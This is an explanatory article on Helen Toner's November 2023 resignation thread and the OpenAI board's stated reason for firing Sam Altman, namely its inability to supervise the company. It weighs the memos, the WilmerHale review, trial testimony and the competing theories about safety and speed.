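# Helen Toner's statement that Sam Altman's firing was about the OpenAI board's ability to supervise the company

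## What Toner said when she left the board, and what she left out

Helen Toner is an Australian researcher who works on AI policy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. From 2021 until November 2023 she sat on the board of OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT. On 17 November 2023 she and three other directors fired OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. He got his job back within days, after nearly all the staff threatened to quit. On the evening of 29 November Toner announced her own departure in five short posts on the social network X (the resignation thread). In the third post she wrote that the firing was about the board's ability to supervise the company, and that the directors had not wanted to slow OpenAI's work.

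Two other explanations were already circulating. One was that the directors fired Altman because they disagreed with him about the dangers of AI or wanted slower development. The other was that they had learned of an alarming advance in OpenAI's own laboratories. Toner's explanation, that the firing was about the board's ability to supervise the company, is the least dramatic of the three, and it makes little sense without some idea of the board's purpose.

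### A board that answered to a mission

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at most intellectual tasks, benefits all of humanity. Computing power cost more than its donors gave, so in 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary that could take outside money. Under the terms described in a public post (OpenAI, 2019), investors could earn up to a cap, which for the first of them was 100 times their stake. Anything beyond that belonged to the nonprofit, whose board controlled the company. The paperwork for staff and investors opened with a big purple box warning that the mission came ahead of their financial stake. OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), the contract for a holding company through which people held stakes in OpenAI, still stated on its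 first page that the company "may never make a profit" and had no obligation to try.

Directors of an ordinary company owe a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to act in someone else's interest, to the corporation and its shareholders. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) quotes the phrase "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" from OpenAI's Charter, its public statement of principles. The firm thought this language may have complicated the directors' position when they fired Altman, since they also had the usual duties of nonprofit directors. Investors had no seat on the board, as The Economist's *OpenAI's weird governance structure meant investors had no say* explained soon after the firing. Microsoft, which had invested more than $10 billion, had no seat either.

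The bylaws in OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), filed with California's attorney general, had the chief executive run the business "subject to control of the Board" and let the board remove any officer "with or without cause". Each director had one vote, and a majority decided. The directors were also the nonprofit's only members, and a majority of members could remove a director by signing a written consent, without a meeting or warning. Leaving aside any rights Altman may have had under an employment contract, the directors therefore needed no reason to fire him.

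OpenAI's *Our structure* describes a later reorganisation, in October 2025, that left the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, in control of the business. Firing the chief executive has apparently become harder. It now takes two-thirds of the non-employee directors, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026), a newsletter item about an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

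OpenAI's board had six members in November 2023. Three were co-founders who worked at the company: Altman; Greg Brockman, its president and the board's chairman; and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. The other three came from outside: Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Toner. A majority of six is four, so the outsiders needed one of the founders to remove Altman, and Sutskever joined them.

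### From 17 to 29 November

The four directors voted to fire Altman on 16 November, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, and told him on a video call the next day, a Friday. OpenAI (2023) announced that the board had concluded he was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which was "hindering its ability to exercise its responsibilities". Brockman, whom the others had kept out of the decision, lost the chair and resigned from the company that day (O'Brien, 2023). On Sunday night the four defended their decision in a memo to staff and brought in Emmett Shear, a former executive of the streaming site Twitch, as interim chief executive. Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave, including Sutskever, who had changed his mind. Late on Tuesday 21 November the company announced an agreement in principle for Altman to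 return under a new board (PBS, 2023). Its members would be Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, as chair, the former Treasury secretary Larry Summers, and D'Angelo, the only one of the four to keep a seat. The changes became official on Wednesday 29 November (Metz, 2023).

### The five posts

Toner (2023) published her first post at 1:20 a.m. UTC on 30 November. It was still 8:20 p.m. on the 29th in Washington and 5:20 p.m. in San Francisco, which is why sources give both dates. Altman and Taylor had written to staff about the new board that same afternoon, and Altman had thanked Toner and McCauley in his message for "investing a huge amount of effort in this process".

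In the first post she resigned, "officially", and thanked the people who had told her they knew the board's decisions "have always been driven by our commitment to OpenAI's mission". In the second she observed that much had been written and more would follow, and pointed to the inquiry that the incoming board was to supervise, "a full independent review to determine the best next steps". Altman and Taylor had promised staff a review as well; the word "full" was Toner's. (The law firm WilmerHale carried it out, and in March 2024 OpenAI published a summary and kept Altman in charge.)

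Toner gave her explanation in the two sentences of the third post. She wrote that "our decision was about the board's ability to effectively supervise the company", which she said "was our role and responsibility". Acknowledging the speculation, she added that "we were not motivated by a desire to slow down OpenAI's work".

The last two posts are courtesies. Toner recalled that OpenAI already looked like a special organisation when she joined in 2021, and called it an honour to have been part of it. She said she respected the OpenAI team, wished "Adam, Bret and Larry" well on the new board, and said she would keep working on AI policy, safety and security. Robison (2023), in *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*, noted that her good wishes did not mention Altman.

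### Two claims in the third post

Toner said that the decision to fire Altman was about oversight, the board's work of supervising the chief executive and the company, and that the directors had no desire to slow OpenAI down. These claims need separate checking because either could be true without the other. The directors might have wanted slower development and also found that they could not supervise Altman. Or they might have had no view on speed but fired him for a reason unrelated to oversight, such as his outside business interests.

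Toner also denied only one motive, the wish to slow OpenAI's work. She did not write that safety was irrelevant, and her statement that the firing was about supervision leaves plenty of room for it, because safety was one of the things a board with OpenAI's mission had to supervise. A director who cannot find out whether the company tested a model properly has both an oversight problem and a safety problem. Toner did not go further until a week later, when she attributed the firing to a lack of trust and not to AI safety, according to Robison's summary of her interview with the *Wall Street Journal*.

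Toner also made both claims in the plural. "Our decision" and "we were not motivated" refer to the motives of four people, one of whom had since publicly recanted. Toner could speak with authority about her own motives, but she could report only what she had seen and heard of the others'.

### The announced reason in other words

The New York Times' *OpenAI board stands by decision to force Sam Altman out* (2023) quotes a memo that all four directors signed and sent to staff on 19 November. In it they make at least Toner's affirmative claim, that the firing was about the board's ability to supervise the company, in wording very close to hers.

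| Date | Text | Altman's conduct | Effect on the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 November | Public announcement (OpenAI) | "not consistently candid" | hindered "its ability to exercise its responsibilities" |
| 19 November | Memo to staff (The New York Times) | "behavior and lack of transparency" | undermined "the board's ability to effectively supervise the company" |
| 29 November | Resignation thread (Toner) | not mentioned | decision was about "the board's ability to effectively supervise the company" |

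The key phrase of the thread matches the memo word for word, and the memo is a plainer version of the announcement. On the 17th and the 19th, the directors had said that they could not do their job because Altman was not open with them. In her thread on 29 November, Toner said that supervision had been at stake but left out Altman's lack of openness. The Star's *OpenAI's Altman ouster was result of drawn-out tensions* (2023), a Bloomberg report from December, linked the two again, reporting that the directors had worried that Altman was not always fully transparent and that they could not effectively supervise him without a clear picture from him.

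The board gave the oversight explanation on the day it fired Altman and repeated it two days later, so Toner did not invent it after losing the fight to remove him. The explanation could still be false, because the four directors could have agreed on a convenient account early and kept to it.

There was less evidence for the negative claim. Nothing that the *Times* quoted from the directors' memo concerns the speed of OpenAI's work. The closest evidence is in a different memo, from Saturday 18 November. Axios' *No "malfeasance" behind Sam Altman's firing, OpenAI memo says* (2023) printed this memo, in which Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told staff that the cause was a "breakdown in communications" and had nothing to do with malfeasance or with the company's financial, business, safety or security practices. But Lightcap was passing on his understanding of a decision in which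 he had no vote.

### What the thread leaves out

Toner gave no example of anything the board had tried and failed to supervise. She gave examples later, in a May 2024 podcast that Fortune (2024) reported and in sworn testimony in May 2026. The Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026) reports that she told jurors how the directors had found out about ChatGPT. In the thread, she did not name Altman or accuse him of anything. She did not mention Q*, the internal research project that Reuters had a week earlier connected with the firing. She also did not explain why the board had moved so abruptly, or say whether she would do it again.

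One of the first replies asked how Toner had "managed to say literally nothing" in five posts. In an archived copy of the thread, that reply has 6,560 likes, compared with 7,065 for Toner's opening post and 829 for her third, which gave the reason for Altman's firing. Several other replies made the same complaint, and one scoffed at the word "resigned".

The first press coverage focused on Toner's denial. About four hours after the thread appeared, Business Insider's *A former OpenAI board member says Sam Altman's firing wasn't 'motivated by...'* (2023) put the denial in its headline and opening line, quoted that sentence, and left out the one about supervision. The denial was news because people had speculated for twelve days that Altman was moving too fast for his board. The official reason had never caught on. Axios' *What OpenAI's board was thinking* (2023) had said on 21 November that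 many observers assumed there had to be a bigger one, and to them a sentence about supervision sounded like boilerplate or a hint at something worse. Gizmodo's *The Old OpenAI Board* later called it "somewhat ominous".

The consumer-advocacy group Public Citizen accepted Toner's statement without question. In a letter to California's attorney general about OpenAI's nonprofit status, it called her "exactly right" about the board's role and argued that the directors seemed to have lost their seats precisely for trying to perform that role.

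### Why she may have held back

Toner did not say in the thread why she was so brief, so any explanation is inference. The most obvious reason is the pending review, which she mentioned one post before she explained the firing. Someone who expects to give evidence to an inquiry has good reason not to argue the case in public first. But the review cannot account for the whole silence, because the directors were reluctant to explain the firing before anyone had commissioned a review. Their memo of 19 November cited no specific incidents either, and *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* describes a meeting at which they were still reluctant after executives gave them 30 minutes to explain the firing, resign, or watch the executive team quit.

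Legal risk fits those dates better. According to Fortune (2023), *Forbes* was reporting by 18 November that investors planned to team up with Microsoft and threaten lawsuits. Toner later told the *Journal* that an OpenAI lawyer had warned her that the firing might bring down the company, and that she would breach her fiduciary duties if she did not resign at once. She took this as intimidation. Under the 2017 bylaws, OpenAI "may" cover a former director's legal costs but does not have to. Unless insurance or a separate contract protected her, Toner would have depended on the new board's goodwill for help with any lawsuit. Publicly accusing Altman on the day he formally got his job back could have left her with large legal bills.

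She may also have been protecting other people, since almost any concrete example might have revealed who supplied it. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* reports that Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, had told directors she had doubts about Altman, and that Murati, Sutskever and Toner had begun to document his actions. By 29 November Murati was working under Altman again, and Altman had told staff that discussions were under way about how Sutskever could continue his work at OpenAI.

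Toner again declined to discuss specifics in her interview with the *Journal* on 7 December, where she had far more room than in her five posts, so a lack of space does not explain why she left them out.

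## What it means for a board to be unable to supervise a company

Toner did not give specifics until May 2024, after the law firm had finished its review. In a podcast interview, The TED AI Show's *What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation* (2024), she argued that OpenAI's board existed to keep the company's public mission ahead of profit. To do that, it had to oversee the chief executive, but it got most of its information from him. By the autumn of 2023, the directors who fired Altman "just couldn't believe things that Sam was telling us", so they could not do their job while he remained chief executive.

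David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, described a nonprofit board's job when he testified in Musk v. Altman, which went to trial in Oakland in the spring of 2026. In that lawsuit, Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, accused its leaders of abandoning the nonprofit mission. According to Piedmont Exedra, Schizer told the jury that a nonprofit board oversees the people who manage the organisation rather than managing it itself, and that one of its most important duties is to choose and evaluate the chief executive. Musk's side was paying Schizer $1,500 an hour, but few people would dispute his description, which matches ordinary practice.

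The outside directors depended heavily on Altman. They had other careers, and Toner lived at least part of the time in Washington. Sutskever said in a deposition (sworn questioning before trial) on 1 October 2025 that he saw McCauley at OpenAI about as often as the board met. The outside directors did not depend on Altman entirely, since Sutskever and Brockman worked at the company and sat on the board, and the outsiders could talk to other executives. But Toner said the executives who eventually confided in the board had not felt comfortable doing so earlier. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports that McCauley made the same point to the jury about the board's mandate to oversee the business: "Our primary way to do that was being called into question."

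The argument for firing Altman also assumes that nothing short of removing him would have fixed the problem. Toner said that the directors had been trying to set up better structures and processes, and that in October 2023 two executives told them there was no point in giving him feedback because he would not change. That assumption is the weakest part of the argument because it depends on a prediction about how Altman would behave.

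### Disagreeing with a board and misinforming it

A chief executive can oppose his board without making supervision impossible. If he tells the directors he thinks they are wrong, they can argue with him, outvote him and, if he ignores the vote, dismiss him. Those powers are much less useful if he agrees with the directors and then misinforms them, because they vote on false information about the company and cannot tell whether he carried out their decision, since he is the one who reports back to them.

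Toner described one episode of each kind in her deposition. *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026) quotes it at length. In one, Altman wanted to give several hundred thousand dollars to the campaign of Will Hurd, a politician he expected to return to OpenAI's board. Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo told him that it seemed very inappropriate. Toner took the proposal as a sign of "total disregard for the board's independence". Perhaps it was, but supervision worked in this case, because Altman told the directors about the idea and dropped it when they objected.

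The other episode concerned D'Angelo's seat. In April 2023 Altman emailed the board that D'Angelo's conflict of interest had grown too large, because his company, Quora, sold access to chatbots from several AI developers. The directors had already agreed that a conflict was unacceptable if a director was closely involved with a company training its own competing models, and Quora did not train any. Brockman then offered a different reason, that D'Angelo's double role as customer and director was causing communication problems inside OpenAI. Toner persuaded Altman to agree to raise this with D'Angelo before anyone removed him. She testified that she later learned Altman had never really tried to solve the problem with D'Angelo. She concluded that Altman and Brockman were looking for an excuse to remove a director who had become more active. If her account is right, Altman did not carry out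 the board's remedy as he had agreed to, and for some time she had no way of knowing.

Some conduct falls in between. Toner testified that Altman stalled on adding an AI safety expert to the board and proposed people with commercial backgrounds instead. Proposing other candidates is open disagreement, but stalling is harder to classify because directors may not recognise it for months.

### Three cases from the interview

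Toner said on the podcast that the board had no advance notice of ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and learned of it on Twitter. Three directors worked at the company, so "the board" must mean the outside members. At trial she added that she had not been surprised, because she was used to the board being poorly informed. She took the episode as evidence that Altman "was not motivated to help the board perform the oversight role", according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026).

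Toner's accounts of how she heard about the release differ a little. Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial* quotes a courtroom report that she first learned of it after an employee asked another director whether the board knew. Both accounts could be true, and Altman didn't tell her in either. Shivon Zilis, who was on the board at the time, supported the substance, testifying that the entire board had voiced "extreme concern" about a launch "without any semblance of board communication". Zilis is hardly neutral, since she works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

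Altman may reasonably have thought the release of ChatGPT too minor to mention, since OpenAI presented it as a research preview and developers already had access to similar models. The directors also kept him on for another year. The case is good evidence that they were ill-informed, but not that he deceived them.

OpenAI launched its startup fund in 2021 to invest in young AI companies, and by May 2023 the fund had $175 million in commitments. Axios' *Sam Altman owns OpenAI's venture capital fund* (2024) reported, based on federal securities filings, that Altman legally owned the fund, not OpenAI or the nonprofit. Toner testified that the outside directors learned this by accident, after people at a dinner asked D'Angelo about the fund's structure and he emailed the board and some executives to find out. She said in the podcast that until then Altman had constantly described himself as an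 independent director with no financial interest in the company.

OpenAI told Axios that it had put the fund in Altman's name because that was the quickest way to start, and that the arrangement was always temporary. It removed him as owner in April 2024. The company said then that he had "no personal investment or financial interest" in the fund, according to Quartz, but Toner testified that he had a financial stake. That disagreement remains publicly unresolved. Toner was also complaining about disclosure, which OpenAI's statement about profit did not address. A board has reason to care who owns such a fund even if the owner earns nothing from it. Axios asked whether Altman could have kept the fund if he had stayed fired, and whether any contract prevented that, but got no answer.

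Altman also confirmed at trial that he holds an indirect interest in OpenAI through Y Combinator, the start-up incubator he used to run, as Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reports. Musk's lawyer pressed him on why he hadn't mentioned this interest when he told a Senate committee in 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI.

The third case is about Toner herself. In October 2023 she and two colleagues published a paper for policymakers on how governments and companies can make their intentions about AI believable, chiefly by taking steps that would leave them worse off if they backed down. It compared OpenAI with Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI staff, and treated Anthropic's decision to hold back a chatbot as a signal of restraint. Hetzner (2024), in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*, writes that the paper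 portrayed Anthropic's approach to safety more favorably than OpenAI's and enraged Altman. The criticism came at a bad time for OpenAI because the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company.

Toner told The TED AI Show that the content of the paper had nothing to do with the firing. She said the problem was that Altman "started lying to other board members" in an effort to get rid of her. Altman was entitled to want her gone. Sutskever testified that he had at one point expressed support for removing her, and that the article struck him as "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director. Altman's alleged offence was misreporting another director's opinion. McCauley confirmed in her deposition that one reason for the firing was Altman's misrepresentation that McCauley had said Toner should obviously leave.

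McCauley's account is strong evidence because she knew what she had said. Her view would also have mattered most, since removing Toner took four of the six votes. If Brockman sided with Altman, and Sutskever stuck to the support he had expressed, McCauley would have been the fourth. A false report that she already agreed could have persuaded the others to act, which makes this the clearest of the three examples of misinformation interfering with the board's decisions.

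The show invited Altman to respond to the interview, but Bret Taylor, the new chairman, replied instead. Taylor said he was disappointed that Toner kept revisiting these issues. He cited the WilmerHale review and the employees who had wanted Altman back, but did not dispute any of her examples.

### The Sutskever memo

Toner gave that interview six months after losing her seat, and she may have explained her reasons more neatly than she would have at the time. Sutskever wrote his 52-page memo on Altman's conduct before the firing, so it does not have this problem.

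He testified that he had been telling the three outside directors about his concerns, and that they, most likely through D'Angelo, asked him for supporting screenshots. Most of the screenshots he used came from Murati, the chief technology officer. He sent the finished document only to the three directors, using a form of disappearing email, because he was afraid it would leak. He kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions "disappear". He wrote a similar memo criticising Brockman.

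On the first page of his memo, Sutskever accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of setting them against one another. One section concerned what Altman had told Murati about whether a model needed a safety review. Another accused him of telling Sutskever and a fellow researcher conflicting things about how the company would be run, and a third described "subtle retaliation" against Murati for giving Altman feedback. Sutskever believed that the right response was to fire Altman. He confirmed on the stand in May 2026 that he had written the memo, according to *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026).

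The memo is stronger evidence of the directors' motive than anything they said later, because they had it when they voted. Its main charge was dishonesty. It is weaker evidence that the charges were true, because Sutskever was making a case to people who had asked for one. He had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, and he testified that he had been waiting until a majority of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam".

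The memo also does not fully match the oversight explanation. The episodes lawyers raised in the deposition are mostly about how Altman treated his executives, and a chief executive could mislead his staff while being honest with his board. The memo is still relevant to oversight because directors who doubt the chief executive would naturally turn to his senior staff, and Sutskever was telling the board that Altman misled the staff too.

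### What the directors and Altman said under oath

Jurors watched Toner's recorded deposition on 6 May 2026. She said the directors had talked of "a pattern of behavior" by Altman with "no one single cause", and that it related to "his honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight". She also listed the complaints from two members of his management team and "his manipulation of board processes". Her testimony added to the explanation in her resignation thread, which had not said what made supervision so hard.

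McCauley's recording followed a day later. She spoke of "buckets of concerns": resistance to oversight, lies, and the worries of senior leaders. *OpenAI CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of Lying,' Jury Told* (Atkins, 2026) takes its headline from the same testimony. The extracts in Heath are more useful because they show a lawyer putting six incidents to McCauley one at a time, and McCauley agreeing that each had contributed. Five involved something that Altman had allegedly misstated or failed to disclose: the ChatGPT launch, the remark about Toner, and three matters of safety review. The sixth was foot-dragging over a new director. The lawyer chose the incidents and the wording, so McCauley might have drawn up a different list. Still, if the directors had mainly objected to Altman's policies, one would expect more of the incidents to be about policy.

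Altman testified on 12 May and denied the charge in general terms, saying "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked whether he had misled people in business, and Altman answered "I do not think so", according to DW. When Molo asked if he always told the truth, Altman said "I’m sure there are some times in my life when I did not", Ruwitch reported in *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026).

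The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that Altman would not concede that the board had removed him for lying, and instead blamed miscommunication and a breakdown in trust. His account is closer to Toner's than it sounds, because a board that cannot trust its chief executive's reports cannot supervise him, whether he is deceiving it or communicating badly. But the two accounts imply different remedies. Directors can try to fix miscommunication with written reports, regular briefings and direct access to staff, none of which works well against someone determined to mislead them. If Altman's version is true, most of Toner's argument still holds, but not the part that justified firing him.

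The trial did not settle which version is right, and OpenAI's win neither clears Altman of the directors' accusations nor supports them. On 18 May the nine jurors deliberated for two hours and found that Musk had sued too late. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that their verdict was advisory and that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it the same day. Fortune (2026) quotes her as saying that "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the jury's finding, which concerned only the deadline. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal. According to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit*, the case ended before the jurors could consider its merits. Even a verdict on the merits would have concerned breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, not the board's reasons for firing Altman.

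### Objections to the directors' account

Sutskever himself testified that the process "was rushed" because the board was inexperienced "in board matters". In his memo he had suggested people the directors might want to talk to, but he did not know whether anyone had followed this up. Murati, his main source, testified that the board "had not followed a process that could be trusted". Toner answered that the directors had discussed the matter intensively for several weeks, and that they told almost nobody because they expected Altman to do everything he could to stop them. A better reply is that people can decide hastily and still act for the reason they give. The haste casts more doubt on whether the directors needed to fire him, since they had not interviewed the people who might have told them whether a lesser remedy would work.

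The board's silence towards the staff is harder to excuse. Murati pressed board members for a fuller justification at the time, and if supervision had broken down, they should have been able to name something they had failed to supervise. Toner said that employees were afraid of retaliation, which is a good reason to withhold anything an executive had told the board in confidence. But the directors knew about ChatGPT and the startup fund from their own experience, and could have described both to staff in a paragraph without exposing anyone. Legal caution may account for the rest of their silence, or they may have overestimated how much people would take on trust. They did not invent the grievances afterwards, since the memo and Altman's ownership of the fund both predate the firing.

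The firing may also have been a power struggle in which Toner helped to remove Altman before he could remove her. The timing fits, because he was trying to push her out only weeks before the vote. D'Angelo had faced a similar attempt in April, and Sutskever had been waiting for a favourable balance on the board. Sutskever also recalled that, on the weekend after the firing, the directors briefly discussed a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership, and that Toner seemed the most supportive.

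Self-protection cannot explain all four votes, however. Sutskever had at one point wanted Toner off the board himself, so he was not voting to save her seat. Toner also said that talks about firing Altman were already serious when he tried to remove her. And if a chief executive tries to remove the directors who watch him most closely, those who resist are protecting both their own positions and the board's ability to supervise him. The power-struggle reading would seriously weaken Toner's account only if Altman had sought her removal openly and honestly, and McCauley testified that he did not.

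Much of the memo was second-hand. Sutskever testified that he "fully believed" what Murati gave him and that it had not occurred to him to check it with the other people involved. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". One passage, on why Altman had left Y Combinator, was based on something Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had told Murati, who then told Sutskever.

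Murati has since answered part of this objection by testifying first-hand that Altman lied to her, as Peters reported in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* (2026). Sutskever had little to gain by defending the memo, since he still held a financial interest in OpenAI and thought the company was probably paying his lawyers. The outside directors also had evidence besides the memo. They had found out about ChatGPT and the fund on their own, and Toner said the two executives had spoken to the board directly and sent it screenshots. In his deposition, Sutskever gave no such backing for the Y Combinator passage and said he never asked Lightcap about it.

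## Whether the firing was a dispute about safety or speed

Vinod Khosla, who describes himself as OpenAI's first venture investor, was a prominent advocate of the view that the directors fired Altman over the dangers of AI or to slow OpenAI down. In an opinion piece for The Information during the crisis, he blamed the decision on the directors' "religion of 'effective altruism' and its misapplication" and argued that it could have set back enormous benefits, such as free doctors for everyone.

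Effective altruism is a philanthropic movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Many of them worry that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. The label already had bad associations in November 2023. Fortune (2023) pointed out on the Monday after the firing that the movement had links to FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that had collapsed in scandal a year earlier.

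Khosla had money at stake, and much of his argument has nothing to do with AI. He wrote that "the benefits of good founders far outweigh the risks of bad ones", which is a reason for boards to leave founders alone whatever the complaint. Someone who believes that could object to the firing even if the directors had shown him proof of dishonesty.

### Why people believed it

The explanation fitted what people knew about the directors. Toner's *Wall Street Journal* interview of December 2023, reprinted by Kanebridge News as *The OpenAI Board Member Who Clashed With Sam Altman Shares Her Side*, describes her as a formerly active effective altruist who had begun to distance herself from the movement. She had worked at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that makes grants based on the movement's principles, and had succeeded her former manager there, Holden Karnofsky, on OpenAI's board. Karnofsky's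 wife co-founded Anthropic. McCauley also had connections to effective-altruist organisations. Weeks before the firing, Altman had tried to remove Toner from the board over a paper that compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic.

The Daily Beast's *How AI Doomerism Caused OpenAI's Sam Altman Firing Fiasco* said all the directors who fired Altman shared an ideology "to varying degrees". It also quoted an OpenAI spokesman's denial: "None of our board members are effective altruists." Common Dreams cited *New York Times* reporting that tension had been building for more than a year, partly over Altman's pursuit of commercial growth at the possible expense of safety.

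Toner herself provided the best quotation for the view that the firing was a dispute about safety or speed. When OpenAI's lawyer warned that the firing could bring down the company, she replied, "That would actually be consistent with the mission," startling some of the executives in the room.

She told the *Journal* she had meant that OpenAI's mission does not by definition require OpenAI to survive, and added that the directors had all worked hard to keep the company going. Her reading of the mission is correct, though saying this to people whose jobs were in danger was remarkably tactless. She made the remark after the firing, in an argument about whether to reverse it, so it is good evidence of what she was prepared to risk to keep Altman out but much weaker evidence of why she had wanted him out.

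### Four claims that people run together

Someone who says that the firing "was about safety" could mean any of these:

- The directors disagreed with Altman about a particular safety decision, such as whether to release a certain model.
- They wanted OpenAI to slow down.
- They thought AI was dangerous enough that the person building it had to be unusually honest with them.
- Safety was one of the subjects on which he misinformed them.

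A dispute over a particular model or over speed would be an alternative to Toner's explanation that the board could not supervise the company. Fear of AI and misreporting about safety would be compatible with her explanation, since they would help explain why the directors cared so much about supervision.

In her thread, Toner denied only that the board had fired Altman to slow down OpenAI's work. She later told the *Journal* that the firing was about trust, not safety. But in the same interview she argued that, because the board no longer trusted Altman, firing him was consistent with its duty to ensure that AI systems are built responsibly. That argument works only if a chief executive's honesty has some bearing on safety.

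There is other evidence that fear of AI raised the stakes. Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* recalled that the founders chose a nonprofit partly because they did not want a single for-profit company to control superintelligence, so worrying about who controlled the technology was part of the directors' job. *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI* (Farrow and Marantz, 2026) reports that Sutskever told another director he did not think Altman should "have his finger on the button". On the weekend after the firing, Murati told Altman that the directors "don't care if everyone quits" and just did not want his "hand on agi", according to text messages quoted in *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026). Both remarks concern Altman's fitness to run the project, and neither suggests that a more trustworthy person should have run it more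 slowly.

### Shear and the word "specific"

Emmett Shear, the interim chief executive, wrote on X on 20 November that he had checked the directors' reasoning before taking the job, and that "The board did *not* remove Sam over any specific disagreement on safety". He added that he was "not crazy enough" to take the job without the board's support for commercialising OpenAI's models.

Readers online soon argued about the word "specific". Some thought Shear must have included it for a reason, because he could have written that safety played no part if that were true. Others replied that he was tired and rushed, and was passing on what the directors had told him. He may also have known little about the decision. Bloomberg reported that the directors had not explained it even to him, and that he planned to leave if they would not give him their reasons in writing.

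In the same sentence, Shear went on to describe the board's reasoning as "completely different from that", so it is hard to conclude much from one adjective. But his statement is compatible with a broader worry about whether the board could supervise safety work. In a later interview, he went further and said he saw no significant difference between Altman's beliefs and the board's about timelines or danger, though he acknowledged that he could not see into anyone's mind. If he was right, effective altruism explains little about the firing, because beliefs that Altman shared with the directors are unlikely to have divided them.

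Shear's statement about commercialisation is better evidence than his statement about safety. He was about to run the company and would soon have found out if the directors wanted it to stop selling its products. Still, the directors needed a chief executive that night, so they had a strong reason to reassure him.

### The WilmerHale review

Shear had promised to hire an independent investigator within 30 days. He left the job within two days, but the new board took up the idea. A special committee led by Taylor and Summers retained WilmerHale on 8 December 2023. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm reviewed more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews, including with members of the prior board (the six directors in office in November).

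WilmerHale's findings partly supported the directors who fired Altman. The firm found that a breakdown in trust had led to the firing, that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, and that their announcement of 17 November had accurately recounted their "decision and rationales". It found that they had expected the firing to ease management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company. But it also found that they had rushed, had given key stakeholders no notice, and had neither made a full inquiry nor let Altman respond. It concluded that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

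That conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because the bylaws let the directors remove Altman without cause. The summary contains no finding on whether he lied, though some readers inferred that WilmerHale could not have found any lies, reasoning that lying to a board would surely mandate removal. WilmerHale confirmed that the directors gave their real reasons in the board's announcement, but left open whether they were right about him.

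WilmerHale also found that the decision was not prompted by concerns about "product safety or security", "the pace of development", OpenAI's finances, or what the company had told investors, customers or business partners. The finding on pace is the best evidence against the view that the board wanted to slow development. WilmerHale could read the documents and question the directors, and its finding agrees with what Toner had written four months earlier. The finding on safety matches the memo that Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had sent to staff the day after the firing.

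It is harder to judge how far to trust the review, because OpenAI published only the summary. Toner and McCauley later complained that OpenAI had not shared the report inside or outside the company or explained how it had reached its decision, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI board member gives her reasons for Sam Altman's short-lived dismissal* (2024). The committee that hired the firm also had to decide whether to keep a chief executive whom nearly all the staff wanted, and it didn't need a detailed history of the firing to do that.

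Before the trial in Musk v. Altman, Musk asked Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers to exclude WilmerHale's review, arguing that it was hearsay, that it would unfairly prejudice the jury, and that OpenAI had been selective about which confidential legal material it disclosed. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026), issued on 25 March, largely granted his request. OpenAI's witnesses could testify that the company had consulted lawyers about the firing, but not that a prominent firm had investigated independently and that OpenAI had relied on its work, because that would require "a mini-trial on the investigation itself". The judge also saw no basis for admitting the press release with the results. She did not rule on whether WilmerHale had got anything wrong, but her order meant that the trial would not test its findings.

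### The exchange in *The Economist*

The same order allowed lawyers to question Toner about an article that she and McCauley published in *The Economist* on 26 May 2024. The two former directors wrote that Altman's long-standing behaviour had "undermined the board's oversight of key decisions and internal safety protocols". They also reported that senior leaders had brought "grave concerns" to the board, and stood by the firing given the board's duty to "provide independent oversight", as BGR quotes them.

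Taylor and Summers replied in the same magazine four days later. They wrote that the WilmerHale review had "rejected the idea that any kind of ai safety concern necessitated" replacing Altman, and that in six months of almost daily contact they had found him "highly forthcoming". Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of OpenAI, called their reply "deeply misleading, verging on defamatory" in *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection*.

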